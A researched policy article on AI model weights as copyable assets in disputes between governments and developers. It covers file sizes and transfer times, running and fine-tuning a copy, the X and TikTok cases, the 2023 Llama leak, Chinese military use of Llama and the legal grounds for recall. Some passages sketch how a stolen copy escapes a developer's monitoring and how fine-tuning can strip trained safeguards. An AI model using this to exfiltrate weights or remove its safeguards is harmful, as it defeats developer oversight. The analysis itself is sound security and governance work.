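# Model weights as portable assets in disputes between states and AI developers

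## What model weights are and what a copy gives its holder

Model weights are the numbers that determine what an AI model does. Training sets them, and the developer stores them as a file that anyone with access can copy. Whoever has the file and enough computing power can run the model without the company that made it. This makes weights unusual among the things governments and companies dispute, such as telephone networks and social media sites, where a government generally has to deal with the firm that runs the service to get what it wants. A copy of the weights gives a government a working product, though the copy stays as it was on the day it was made.

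A copy of a model's weights may shift leverage, which is the ability to make the other side give way because refusing would harm it more. This became a practical question in 2026, when the US government and the AI developer Anthropic disagreed over the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's models. A copy's value in such a dispute depends first on what the file contains.

### How training makes the file and inference uses it

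A language model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, about four for every three words of English. The weights, also known as parameters, are the numbers in these calculations that training can change. They start out random, and so do the predictions. During training, the developer's computers process one batch of text after another. For each batch, they measure how far the predictions were from the tokens that actually followed, work out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjust all the weights accordingly.

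Meta published the size and training details of Llama, a family of models it released to researchers in early 2023. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that the largest version has 65.2 billion parameters in 80 layers. Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, which works out at about 350,000 rounds of adjustment. The run took about 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs), or roughly a million GPU-hours. Developers usually then train a model further to follow instructions and decline certain requests, which alters the same file.

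Inference means running a trained model. A computer loads the weights into memory, passes the user's text through the model's layers, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. This doesn't change the weights, so they can be reused indefinitely. Each answer uses chip time and electricity, but no step requires contact with the developer.

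Fine-tuning resumes training from the finished weights, using a comparatively small amount of new data, to change how the model behaves. It needs more memory than inference because the computer must store the adjustments as well as the weights, but it takes far less computation than training a model from scratch.

### How big the file is and how fast it moves

The size of the file depends on how many parameters there are and how precisely the developer stores each one. *Fine Tuning LLM for Enterprise* (2024) gives the usual rule: 4 bytes per parameter at 32-bit precision, 2 at 16-bit, 1 at 8-bit and half a byte at 4-bit. So:

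file size = parameters × bytes per parameter

transfer time = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ link speed in bits per second

The largest first-generation Llama model has 65 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, they take up 130 gigabytes (GB), or 1,040 gigabits. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection, which many offices and some homes have, can transfer them in a little over 17 minutes. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters at 1 byte each would take up 1 terabyte (TB), and transferring it over the same connection would take about 2 hours and 13 minutes.

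| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first-generation Llama | 65 billion | 2 | 130 GB | 17 minutes |
| Illustrative large model | 1 trillion | 1 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | mostly 0.5 | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours |

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The chip maker AMD (2026) added up the sizes of the file's 497,220 blocks of numbers and got a total of 1.56 TB. This is somewhat larger than the file would be at half a byte per parameter, because it stores parts of the model at higher precision.

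The table includes an illustrative row because developers of closed models, whose weights stay with the developer and its chosen hosts, seldom publish sizes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, could cite only an outside estimate that the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 took up terabytes. The times in the table are best cases, which assume that nothing interrupts the transfer and that the owner has not capped the rate at which data can leave its network.

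Copying a model's weights takes far less time and money than training it. Training took 21 days on 2,048 GPUs, but an ordinary connection can move the resulting file in minutes. The cost gap is wider for later models. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

### What comes with the copy

A copy of the weights gives its holder everything the model could do on the day it was copied. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability" because it needs no further research before it is useful. The developer cannot meter or suspend the holder's use and has no record of what anyone asks the model. According to RAND, the holder needs only two other things, computing power for inference and the model's architecture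 (the plan of how its layers fit together). An expert might be able to infer the architecture from the weight file.

Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can also fine-tune the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this relatively cheap and straightforward, and think it could let small teams or even individuals improve a public model's abilities without the resources for full training. *Fine Tuning LLM for Enterprise* used an Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory to adapt Meta's Llama 2 to a company's own documents and code. Larger models need more memory, and the weights of Kimi K3 alone take up most of what an eight-GPU server has. The survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) notes that the open availability of large Llama models showed the need for fine-tuning methods that work with limited computing power.

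Fine-tuning matters in a dispute because part of what a government may object to is in the weights. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in the case between Anthropic and the US government, distinguishes three kinds of protection on the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic trains the model towards certain behaviour, runs separate safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and has customers agree to a usage policy. Only the trained behaviour is copied with the weights. The detection software is a separate program, which a thief would leave behind and a customer might receive in reduced form or not at all. The usage policy is a contract and cannot technically restrict use on a machine that Anthropic cannot see into. A holder who dislikes the trained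 behaviour can try to remove it by fine-tuning, but the results depend on the holder's skill.

### What the holder still has to find

To run a copy of the weights, its holder first needs enough chips. For each token, Kimi K3 uses only 16 of the 896 "experts" (blocks of weights) in each layer that has them, or about 103 billion parameters in all. But the next token may use different experts, so the whole 1.56 TB has to sit in GPU memory. AMD fitted it on one server with eight MI355X GPUs, each with 288 gibibytes (GiB) of memory. The weights took up about 191 GiB on each GPU, and a conversation of a million tokens would take another 14 GiB. AMD checked that the answers were correct but made no claims about speed. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of the widely used open-source inference program vLLM, also lists eight chips for Nvidia's B300 and a minimum of 16 for the older B200. Moonshot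 AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service.

It takes roughly 8 GPUs to run the model and 64 to offer it to a large organisation. Most governments could buy or rent one eight-GPU server, if export rules let the chips through. An army or civil service that wanted the model at every desk would need many such servers, which a copy of the weights does not provide.

Software is a smaller obstacle, but existing inference programs may not work with a new architecture. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that most of the assumptions in a serving system fail somewhere on this model. The developers of vLLM, a rival to SGLang, had to redesign how it keeps track of text it has already processed. They also used a small companion model that guesses several tokens ahead for the large one to check, which raised the speed for a single user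 from 118 tokens a second to 370. The companion was trained by another company, Inferact, and is not in Moonshot AI's file.

Both teams could prepare before the release, with Moonshot AI's cooperation. A state with a stolen or seized file could expect no such help, and might not even have the instructions. Kimi K3 needs its input in an exact format, and Moonshot AI warns that quality can become highly unstable if the surrounding software doesn't return the model's earlier reasoning at each turn. Someone without the instructions could therefore run the model and still get poor results. Competent engineers would probably solve these problems in time, so missing software is more likely to delay use of the model than prevent it.

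The training data, the training code and the people who know how to use them are harder to replace. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish the weight file from "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that let a developer build the next model. These are spread across code, documents, conversations and the memories of staff. A weight file can reveal some of them, as the study notes, but it does not provide full instructions for building a model. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the pseudonymous blogger jhallard, goes further and argues that much of the most valuable knowledge in frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far) is tacit, and that a government cannot seize and transfer it. Jhallard worked for some years on the technical side of such a company. This is one insider's judgement, and the essay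 allows that automated research could weaken it by making developers less dependent on particular people.

A holder who lacks the know-how to train a new model has only the version that was copied. Fine-tuning can adapt that version, but Anthropic's evidence in the California case was that nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software, so the developer has to train a new model to replace it. Jhallard calls access to an existing model a "depreciating asset" because rivals keep improving.

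### Three ways of supplying a model

Whether a customer has a copy at all depends on how the developer supplies the model.

When customers use a model over a network, the weights stay on machines that the developer or its chosen host controls. Customers send in text and receive answers, usually through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to call another. The developer can filter requests, replace the model or close the account. Customers need no special equipment. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, for example, lists the required hardware for API users of its V4 model as "N/A".

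A developer can instead have a copy installed on a customer's system, or on one that a contractor runs for the customer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot view the military's prompts to Claude, and cannot alter or shut down a model once it is installed on such a system. The customer may still be unable to copy the file. Most uses of a model do not require the ability to read out all its weights, as RAND points out, and a developer or host can set up a system that answers questions without giving the customer access to the file. A government using such a system can keep using the model for as long as the system runs, but may be unable to fine-tune the model or move it elsewhere.

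An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The licence may be permissive, like the MIT licence DeepSeek chose for the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4, or the developer's own, like Moonshot AI's for Kimi K3. Many developers of open-weight models also sell network access to them, because plenty of customers would rather pay by the token than run a server. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 over the network first and published the weights later the same month. A developer can easily publish weights after offering network access, but it cannot easily withdraw them, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it is public.

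In all of these arrangements, a state that copies the weight file gains the model, while the developer keeps the model, its staff and its other customers. Taking over a power station or a data centre, by contrast, deprives the owner of it, and much of the force of such a threat lies in that loss. A developer whose weights are copied loses exclusivity, so the state no longer has to pay for access, and other customers may not have to either if the state passes the file on. A developer with a large commercial business can tolerate that loss in some cases, so a threat to copy the weights may frighten it less than a threat to its other sales. Copying also lets the state obtain a working model without taking over or ruining the company that built it.

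## How leverage from a user network differs from leverage from weights

A social media company's main asset is its users, and nobody can copy them the way one copies a weight file. They are valuable because of network effects, meaning a product becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. A network of n users has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the number of users roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The formula exaggerates the benefit, since most pairs will never communicate, but it explains why a service with a tenth of the users is usually worth much less than a tenth as much. Advertisers and professional video makers also follow the audience, which adds to the effect.

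Suppose a state seized a social network's code and servers and opened its own version. It would have working software and a record of who follows whom, but it would still need those people to log in and post. If 5% of users, spread evenly, tried the new version in its first week, someone with 200 contacts would find about ten of them there. Most people would then go back to the original out of habit and because their friends were there. Few would gain by moving first, even though many might be happy to move if everyone else did.

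A new owner can still take over a user network if the service keeps running. In 2017 the Chinese company ByteDance bought musical.ly, an app for short videos with 80 million monthly users in the US. It used them to launch TikTok there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. A government that wants power over a user network therefore has little use for a copy of the service, but it can block the service on its territory or force the owner to sell.

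### Brazil and X

Brazil's Supreme Court used the first of these methods against X, formerly Twitter, in 2024. Earlier that year, Justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered X to remove certain accounts as part of an investigation. X stopped complying. It restored Senator Marcos do Val's profile despite a court order suspending it, and on 17 August it announced that it was closing its Brazilian operation, as the news site Congresso em Foco reported. This left X without the legal representative that Brazilian law requires.

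On 28 August Moraes gave Musk 24 hours to name a representative, or X would face suspension. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to make sure X's fines were paid, according to Congresso em Foco. Musk let the deadline pass, and Moraes told the telecommunications regulator to suspend X.

X became unavailable that weekend to its 20 million Brazilian users. The suspension was to last until X blocked the profiles in question, paid its fines and named a representative, Fortune (2024) reported. On 2 September a panel of the court's judges upheld the suspension and backed a daily fine of 50,000 reais, about $8,900, for anyone who reached X through a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. One judge, Luiz Fux, had reservations about fining people who had posted nothing illegal, according to SiliconANGLE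 (2024).

Starlink had about 250,000 customers in Brazil, mostly around the Amazon. It first told the regulator informally that it would not block X until Moraes unfroze its money. Within days it agreed to block X but still called the freeze illegal, according to ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order to block X*.

On 11 September Moraes ordered 18.35 million reais, about $3.3 million, moved from the frozen accounts of X and Starlink to the national treasury. He then unfroze the accounts, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). Brazilians still could not use X, and later that month the court fined the company again, this time for not complying with the suspension. X eventually agreed to follow the court's orders. Access returned gradually from 8 October, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts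 suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024).

The court could threaten X's connection to its Brazilian users and reach money belonging to X and Starlink. X's main threat was to leave Brazil, which gave it little leverage over a court that was itself willing to shut off the service. The court did face political opposition. As dissent over the suspension grew, former president Jair Bolsonaro led a free speech rally on Brazil's Independence Day (JURIST, *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order*, 2024).

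The effect of losing users is hard to separate from the effect of losing money. The timing suggests that the users mattered more, because X stayed blocked for almost four weeks after the court had collected the 18.35 million reais, until it complied. But the new fines also made holding out more expensive.

Moraes wanted X to stop showing certain profiles to Brazilians. X's code would not have helped him, because a copy of X with no users would not have achieved that.

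### TikTok's users and its algorithm

The US government's dispute with ByteDance over TikTok involved both a user network and software that someone could copy, the recommendation algorithm that picks which video each person sees next. Part of the algorithm consists of trained models, so it has something in common with the weights of a language model.

US law gave the government power over TikTok's users. A 2024 act made it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States, for example through an app store or a hosting service, unless ByteDance sold it by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law that month. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) sets out two conditions for the sale. The president had to determine that no foreign adversary would still control the app, which required, among other things, that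 ByteDance own less than 20%. The sale also had to rule out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm.

China had power over TikTok's algorithm through its export controls. In August 2020, when the US was first pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China's commerce ministry added "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis" (as translated in CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog*) to its list of technologies that companies need special permission to export. The new entry did not name TikTok, but the state news agency Xinhua quoted an academic who said it might cover ByteDance's technology.

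The US could make ByteDance choose between selling TikTok's US business and losing its American users. China could not keep the app open in the US, but it could withhold the software that had helped make it popular, so a buyer might get the app without it. A ban would also have hurt the Americans who used TikTok, 82 million a day according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 figure, which made the threat harder for the US government to carry out.

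After talks in Madrid in September 2025, Wang Jingtao of China's internet regulator said that the two governments had reached a basic consensus that included licensing TikTok's algorithm, and that China would review the export of the technology, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The Internet Governance Project (2025), a US research group, cites an investor who told the *Financial Times* that a licensing deal was Beijing's bottom line. Ten days after Wang spoke, the White House's executive order *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* required American security partners to retrain and monitor all recommendation models that use American users' data.

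Since the deal closed in January 2026, a new joint venture has run TikTok in the US. ByteDance owns 19.9% of it, and the three managing investors, Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX, own 15% each. ByteDance still owns the algorithm's intellectual property and licenses a copy to the venture. According to Silver Lake's launch statement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the venture will keep the algorithm in Oracle's US cloud and retrain, test and update it on American users' data. TikTok's global business still runs e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the US. An article in Fortune (2026) predicted that the arrangement would continue to produce meaningful revenue for ByteDance and said it looked much like a plan the company had proposed years earlier.

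It is still unclear how far the venture can manage without ByteDance. In a letter to the venture's chief executive, Senator Markey (2026) asked whether the venture had received a one-time copy of the source code or ByteDance would continue to oversee the code, and which company would train and fine-tune the models. He considers the licence exactly the kind of continuing relationship that Congress wanted to end. He cites estimates from the earlier court case that TikTok's algorithms contain two billion lines of code and would take three years to review. If ByteDance supplied an urgent security update, the venture might have to choose between installing it unchecked and leaving users exposed.

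Seven weeks later the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the venture operates independently of ByteDance and is revising the algorithm itself. This conclusion is weak evidence on Markey's question because the office was deciding whether officials could have TikTok on government phones, and it took its facts about the venture from a letter by the venture's own general counsel.

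How much leverage ByteDance and China have left depends on whether the venture can maintain the algorithm on its own. If it has a complete copy and engineers who understand it, ByteDance can only withhold improvements. If it needs regular updates, ByteDance could let the American service deteriorate by stopping them, and China could perhaps force ByteDance to stop by refusing permission to export them. Before the deal closed, the Internet Governance Project doubted that a venture with only the licensed algorithm could maintain the same level of service.

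Other governments can make similar demands about their own citizens. In November 2026, Germany and Austria called for TikTok's EU business to go to European owners, citing the Chinese state's access to data (Constantin, 2026, *Germany, Austria want TikTok under EU ownership*). TikTok said the plan had no merit. ByteDance could license another copy of the algorithm to a European owner and keep the original, but it would have to give up control of the European users.

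### Platforms and weights compared

The table compares a user network and a file of model weights with TikTok's algorithm, which has features of both.

| | User network | TikTok's algorithm | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone copy it? | No, but the owner can sell it | Yes, and ByteDance licensed a copy | Yes |
| Does it work without the firm? | Only if another operator takes over the service | Unclear, because the licence terms are secret | Yes, given chips and software |
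| Does it lose value with age? | Not while people keep using it, but a long block can ruin it | Probably, without retraining | Yes, as better models appear |
| Who does a cutoff hurt? | The company and its users | The joint venture and its users | Customers who rely on the developer's servers, while the holder of a copy loses only updates and support |

A forced sale takes something away from the owner, while copying weights leaves the developer with its model. ByteDance used to own all of TikTok's US operation and now has a minority stake in the venture that runs the app. The threat of a forced sale can therefore frighten a platform company into concessions even if the government doesn't want the platform sold. A threat to copy weights is mainly useful to a government that wants the copy.

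Delay also affects the two kinds of leverage differently. A platform that a government has blocked probably loses more each week, because its users move to other platforms and may not return. X came back after less than six weeks, when many of its users were presumably still willing to reopen the app. A longer block might have done lasting damage, which gave X a reason to settle early. When a state holds a copy of a model, delay tends to help the developer, because the copy falls behind newer models. How much this matters depends on the task. A model that translates documents well enough today will probably still do so in three years, while one used to look for flaws in an opponent's software may fall behind within months.

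In the disputes over X and TikTok, the government threatened a cutoff, since the companies wanted access to users on its territory. An AI developer may be able to threaten a cutoff itself, because the government is often its customer. Starlink could in principle have done the same in Brazil by threatening to suspend its contracts with the armed forces and the electoral courts. But Brazil could not have copied Starlink's satellites, whereas a government that already has a working copy of a model can keep using it after the developer withdraws.

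### Users, histories and integrations of AI services

AI services also have users with reasons to stay. A chatbot may store years of a person's conversations and preferences. Companies connect models to their databases, write instructions that suit a particular model and test the results. If these ties are strong, an AI developer resembles a platform company more closely, and leverage from weights differs less from leverage from a user network.

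Most of these ties are switching costs, the trouble and expense of changing suppliers. Someone who moves to another chatbot may lose their history, but the new one answers just as well even if none of their friends switch, whereas joining a social network alone is nearly pointless. A model can be fully useful to a single ministry on the day it is installed, because its usefulness doesn't depend on anyone else using it.

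Copying a model's weights is less useful to a state because users' stored histories are usually in separate databases. If the state used the copy to open its own public chatbot, it would start with no users and no records. People might prefer to stay with the developer's service, just as many customers pay for access to open-weight models they could run themselves.

A copy of a model's weights can be more valuable to an agency that has built its software around that model. Switching to a competitor's model would mean rewriting instructions and repeating tests. A copy should respond in much the same way as the original, if it accepts requests in the same format and the agency can replace any search tools or filters the developer ran alongside it. The agency's investment in the model, which would otherwise be a reason to give in to the developer, then becomes a reason to get a copy.

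AI services can also have true network effects. Colleagues who share a workspace with an AI agent all need to be on the same service, and outside programmers may write tools for the most popular one first. A developer can improve its next model by training on users' conversations or learning from their complaints. Someone who obtains a copy of the weights gets none of these benefits. The more an AI service depends on its users in these ways, the more it resembles TikTok, where a copy of the algorithm would be worth far less without the audience.

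So platforms and AI services differ in these attachments only by degree, and how much the attachments matter in a dispute depends on what the government wants. A government that objects to what a popular chatbot tells its citizens is in much the same position as Brazil's Supreme Court. Having a copy of the weights would not change the answers people get from the developer's service, but threatening to block the service might. A government that wants a model to analyse intelligence reports or write software for its own staff does not need a public audience, and a copy can do much of the work it would otherwise have to buy from the developer.

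## The 2023 Llama leak and the difficulty of recalling a copy

To stop someone from using a copy of its model, a developer has to get the copy back or persuade the holder to delete it. Meta tried and failed to do this in March 2023 after its first Llama models leaked to the public, even though no government was trying to keep the files.

### From a controlled release to a torrent

Meta announced Llama on 24 February 2023 and invited researchers to apply for the weights. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta considered applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories case by case, and licensed the weights for noncommercial research. Approved applicants could download the complete files to machines that Meta did not control.

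A week later, on Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the models on the anonymous forum 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. A torrent lets people download a file from one another instead of from a company's server. The link spread quickly. One person asked Meta to add it to its page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

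Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness.

Users soon put the weights on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, posted the text of one request and warned users against uploading the weights.

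On 20 March a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a notice about llama-dl, a repository (a shared project folder) belonging to the AI researcher Shawn Presser. Meta (2023) claimed to own the copyright or other exclusive rights in Llama, and alleged that all or most of the repository's forks (copies made by other users) infringed those rights to the same extent as the original. Because the repository and its forks numbered more than 100, GitHub treated that allegation as enough to act against all 403 of them.

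Presser told The Verge that he had downloaded the models from Facebook, Meta's own site, so he had not needed the torrent. He published the interview under his GitHub name, shawwn.

### Why removing links left the copies in place

GitHub's action made the weights harder to find but could not remove the copies people already had. BitTorrent, the system behind the 4chan link, splits a file into pieces and gives each piece a digital fingerprint. Someone who downloads a piece can immediately share it, and recipients can use the fingerprint to check that it matches the original. The full download remains available as long as the people still sharing it have all the pieces between them. Those who stop sharing still have the files and can upload them again later.

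A recall therefore has to reach almost everyone. Suppose 1,000 people have a copy, and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that they all delete it is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. With ten people, it would be about 90%. So a developer has a reasonable chance of recalling every copy if it finds the leak while only a few cooperative people have the file. The Llama torrent had been public for 17 days when Meta sent its notice to GitHub.

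A developer can lose the ability to recall a model within hours of releasing it. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it the same day because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

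Takedown requests do affect people who want to follow the rules. Researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned Llama to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca, but withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* notes the irony that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's rights while bad actors used the leaked files anyway. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told CyberScoop that this was "the worst place of all", because the model was still relatively closed to the public but any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

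### What outsiders built and how Meta responded

People quickly got Llama running on hardware they already had. One user ran the 65-billion-parameter version on a single Nvidia A100, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The weights would not fit in that chip's memory at two bytes per parameter, so the user probably stored them at lower precision. Simon Willison, a computer scientist, ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory.

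Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, and users prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately. If so, Meta could not have prevented his project just by keeping the files from people it hadn't approved.

In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. The questions covered how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what safeguards it had used to stop the weights from spreading. They also asked what it had done since the leak to track the model and limit the damage, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API instead.

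The senators accepted that open models help outside researchers find flaws. But they thought Meta should have known Llama would spread, and criticised it for doing little to stop the model from helping with crime. In one test, Llama wrote a message asking for money while posing as someone's son, which OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to do. The senators argued that OpenAI could also update ChatGPT in response to abuse, while Llama would "always be available to bad actors".

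Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an open approach to AI, according to VentureBeat. Meta had already said after the leak that it would continue its open research (Fortune, 2023).

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, which anyone who accepted its licence could download and use commercially, except that companies with services above 700 million users needed separate permission. The leak may have made this decision easier, since Meta's attempt to choose who got the first model had failed, but it probably wasn't the main reason. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

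### Chinese military researchers and Meta's licence

Meta's licence for Llama bans its use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", among other things. In 2024 it emerged that researchers working for China's armed forces had used a Llama model anyway.

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three Chinese institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 military dialogue records to make ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering questions relevant to operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

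It is unclear how well ChatBIT worked. Its makers reported that it beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put the tool into service. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, thought it appeared successful in demonstrations. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much, because other models train on trillions of tokens and 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean". But most of those tokens are used in the original training, which Meta had already paid for, so the small number of records doesn't show that ChatBIT was useless.

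Reports also differ on which Llama model the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but give its release date as February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, also names Llama 2, while The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* names Llama-13B. The version matters because anyone could download Llama 2 by accepting the terms. To get the first Llama, the researchers would have needed Meta's approval or a leaked copy.

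Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Pomfret and Pang that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Pomfret and Pang observed that Meta had few ways to enforce its terms because the models were public. ChatBIT's makers had no account for Meta to close, so Meta would have needed help from a court, and a Chinese court seems unlikely to order the PLA to delete a model because an American company objects.

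ChatBIT was one of several cases. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state company that the US says has ties to the PLA, wrote about using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another paper described using Llama to process large amounts of data for the police. Because these are research papers, they show that state institutions ignored the licence but not how much they gained from the model.

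A few days after the ChatBIT report, Meta was promoting Llama for US national security work, according to Fortune (2024). Meta could decide which country's armed forces had its permission to use the model. That permission probably matters to an American defence contractor that Meta could sue, but it matters much less to the PLA.

Many other developers impose no such conditions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. Such licences cannot restrict a model to particular fields of use. DeepSeek released V4 under the MIT licence, so a foreign army would not breach the licence by using the model.

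### Legal grounds for recalling a copy

A developer that wants a court to order the return or deletion of its weights could try contract law, trade secrecy or copyright.

Contract law works best against people who have agreed to a contract. If an approved researcher leaked Llama in breach of Meta's licence, Meta could have sued them, provided it could identify them. Someone who downloaded the torrent without accepting the licence had made no agreement with Meta. Even people who have accepted such terms may be able to challenge them. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, question whether many of AI developers' restrictions on the use of their models are enforceable. They think courts have good reasons to refuse to enforce them, since the terms can discourage honest research and limit competition. They concede that developers would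 then have fewer ways to prevent harmful misuse, but they would rather have legislators decide which uses to ban.

Trade secrecy suits the weights of a closed model better. It can protect almost any information that is valuable because it isn't generally known, as long as the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Law360's *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets* (2024) counts model weights as such information, and Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, also lists trade secrecy as the protection for weights.

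Once anyone can download a model's weights, it is hard to argue that they are still a trade secret, although the owner may still be able to sue the person who leaked them. Meta had also given the Llama weights to outside researchers, so a court would probably have asked whether it had tried hard enough to keep them secret. A developer has a stronger claim against a thief who keeps the only stolen copy private, because the weights are still secret from everyone else. If that thief is a foreign state, though, the developer may have no practical way to enforce the claim.

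Copyright would be the most useful of the three for a recall, because it applies to people who have never made an agreement with the owner. Meta relied on it in its notice to GitHub. GitHub complied, but that doesn't show that Meta had a valid copyright, because US law lets a website protect itself from liability by removing material when it receives a valid notice, without a court first ruling on whether the copyright exists.

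There is a good chance that copyright doesn't protect model weights. Copyright generally requires a human author, and nobody writes the numbers in a weight file. Henderson and Lemley also note that weights are functional, and copyright protects expression, not how something works. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports no settled precedent but describes weights as less likely than source code to qualify.

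The counterargument is that a developer's choices of data and training method might be creative enough to count as authorship. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats this as an open question. It also considers whether weights are a compressed version of the training data, in which case the copyright in that data might extend to them. This would be of little help to a developer like Meta, because writers and publishers own much of the text that language models train on and could then have a claim over the weights.

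Weights do not fit easily into other kinds of intellectual property either. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, describes them as neither expressive works nor discrete inventions. The European Union's separate database right covers systematically arranged collections of independent material. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* notes that a simple search can find any number in a weight file, but that the number means nothing to a person reading it.

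A clear copyright in weights would help developers against companies and websites that obey court orders, but it would not have let Meta remove Llama from the disks of people it could not identify.

### Later leaks and the limits of the precedent

The Llama leak is strong evidence that copies persist. It is weaker evidence about whether someone could obtain the weights of a well-guarded model, because Meta deliberately sent the files to outsiders, and one careless or disloyal recipient was enough to make them public. Developers of closed models avoid this risk, though their systems have other weaknesses.

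Meta also had less to lose than a developer would today. Llama was the most powerful language model available to the public in March 2023, according to CyberScoop, but Meta wasn't selling it and gave away its successor within months. No state had demanded the weights, and Meta wasn't using access to them as a bargaining tool.

A leak in January 2024 came closer to a commercial dispute. The French developer Mistral had given an early customer a model to run, and one of the customer's employees posted it on Hugging Face under the name Miqu. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in early tests it mostly matched or beat the best model Mistral had released openly. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly described it as an old model that was "quantised (and watermarked)", according to VentureBeat. Quantised means stored at lower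 precision to save space. A watermark is a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leaked copy, but the developer can't use it to delete the copy.

Mensch did not ask for Miqu's removal. He joked that the person who posted it "might consider attribution", and said that Mistral had made great progress since training it. He could be relaxed about the leak because the company's business depended on newer models. The leak shows that a paying customer's staff can release weights even when the developer shares them with only a few chosen customers.

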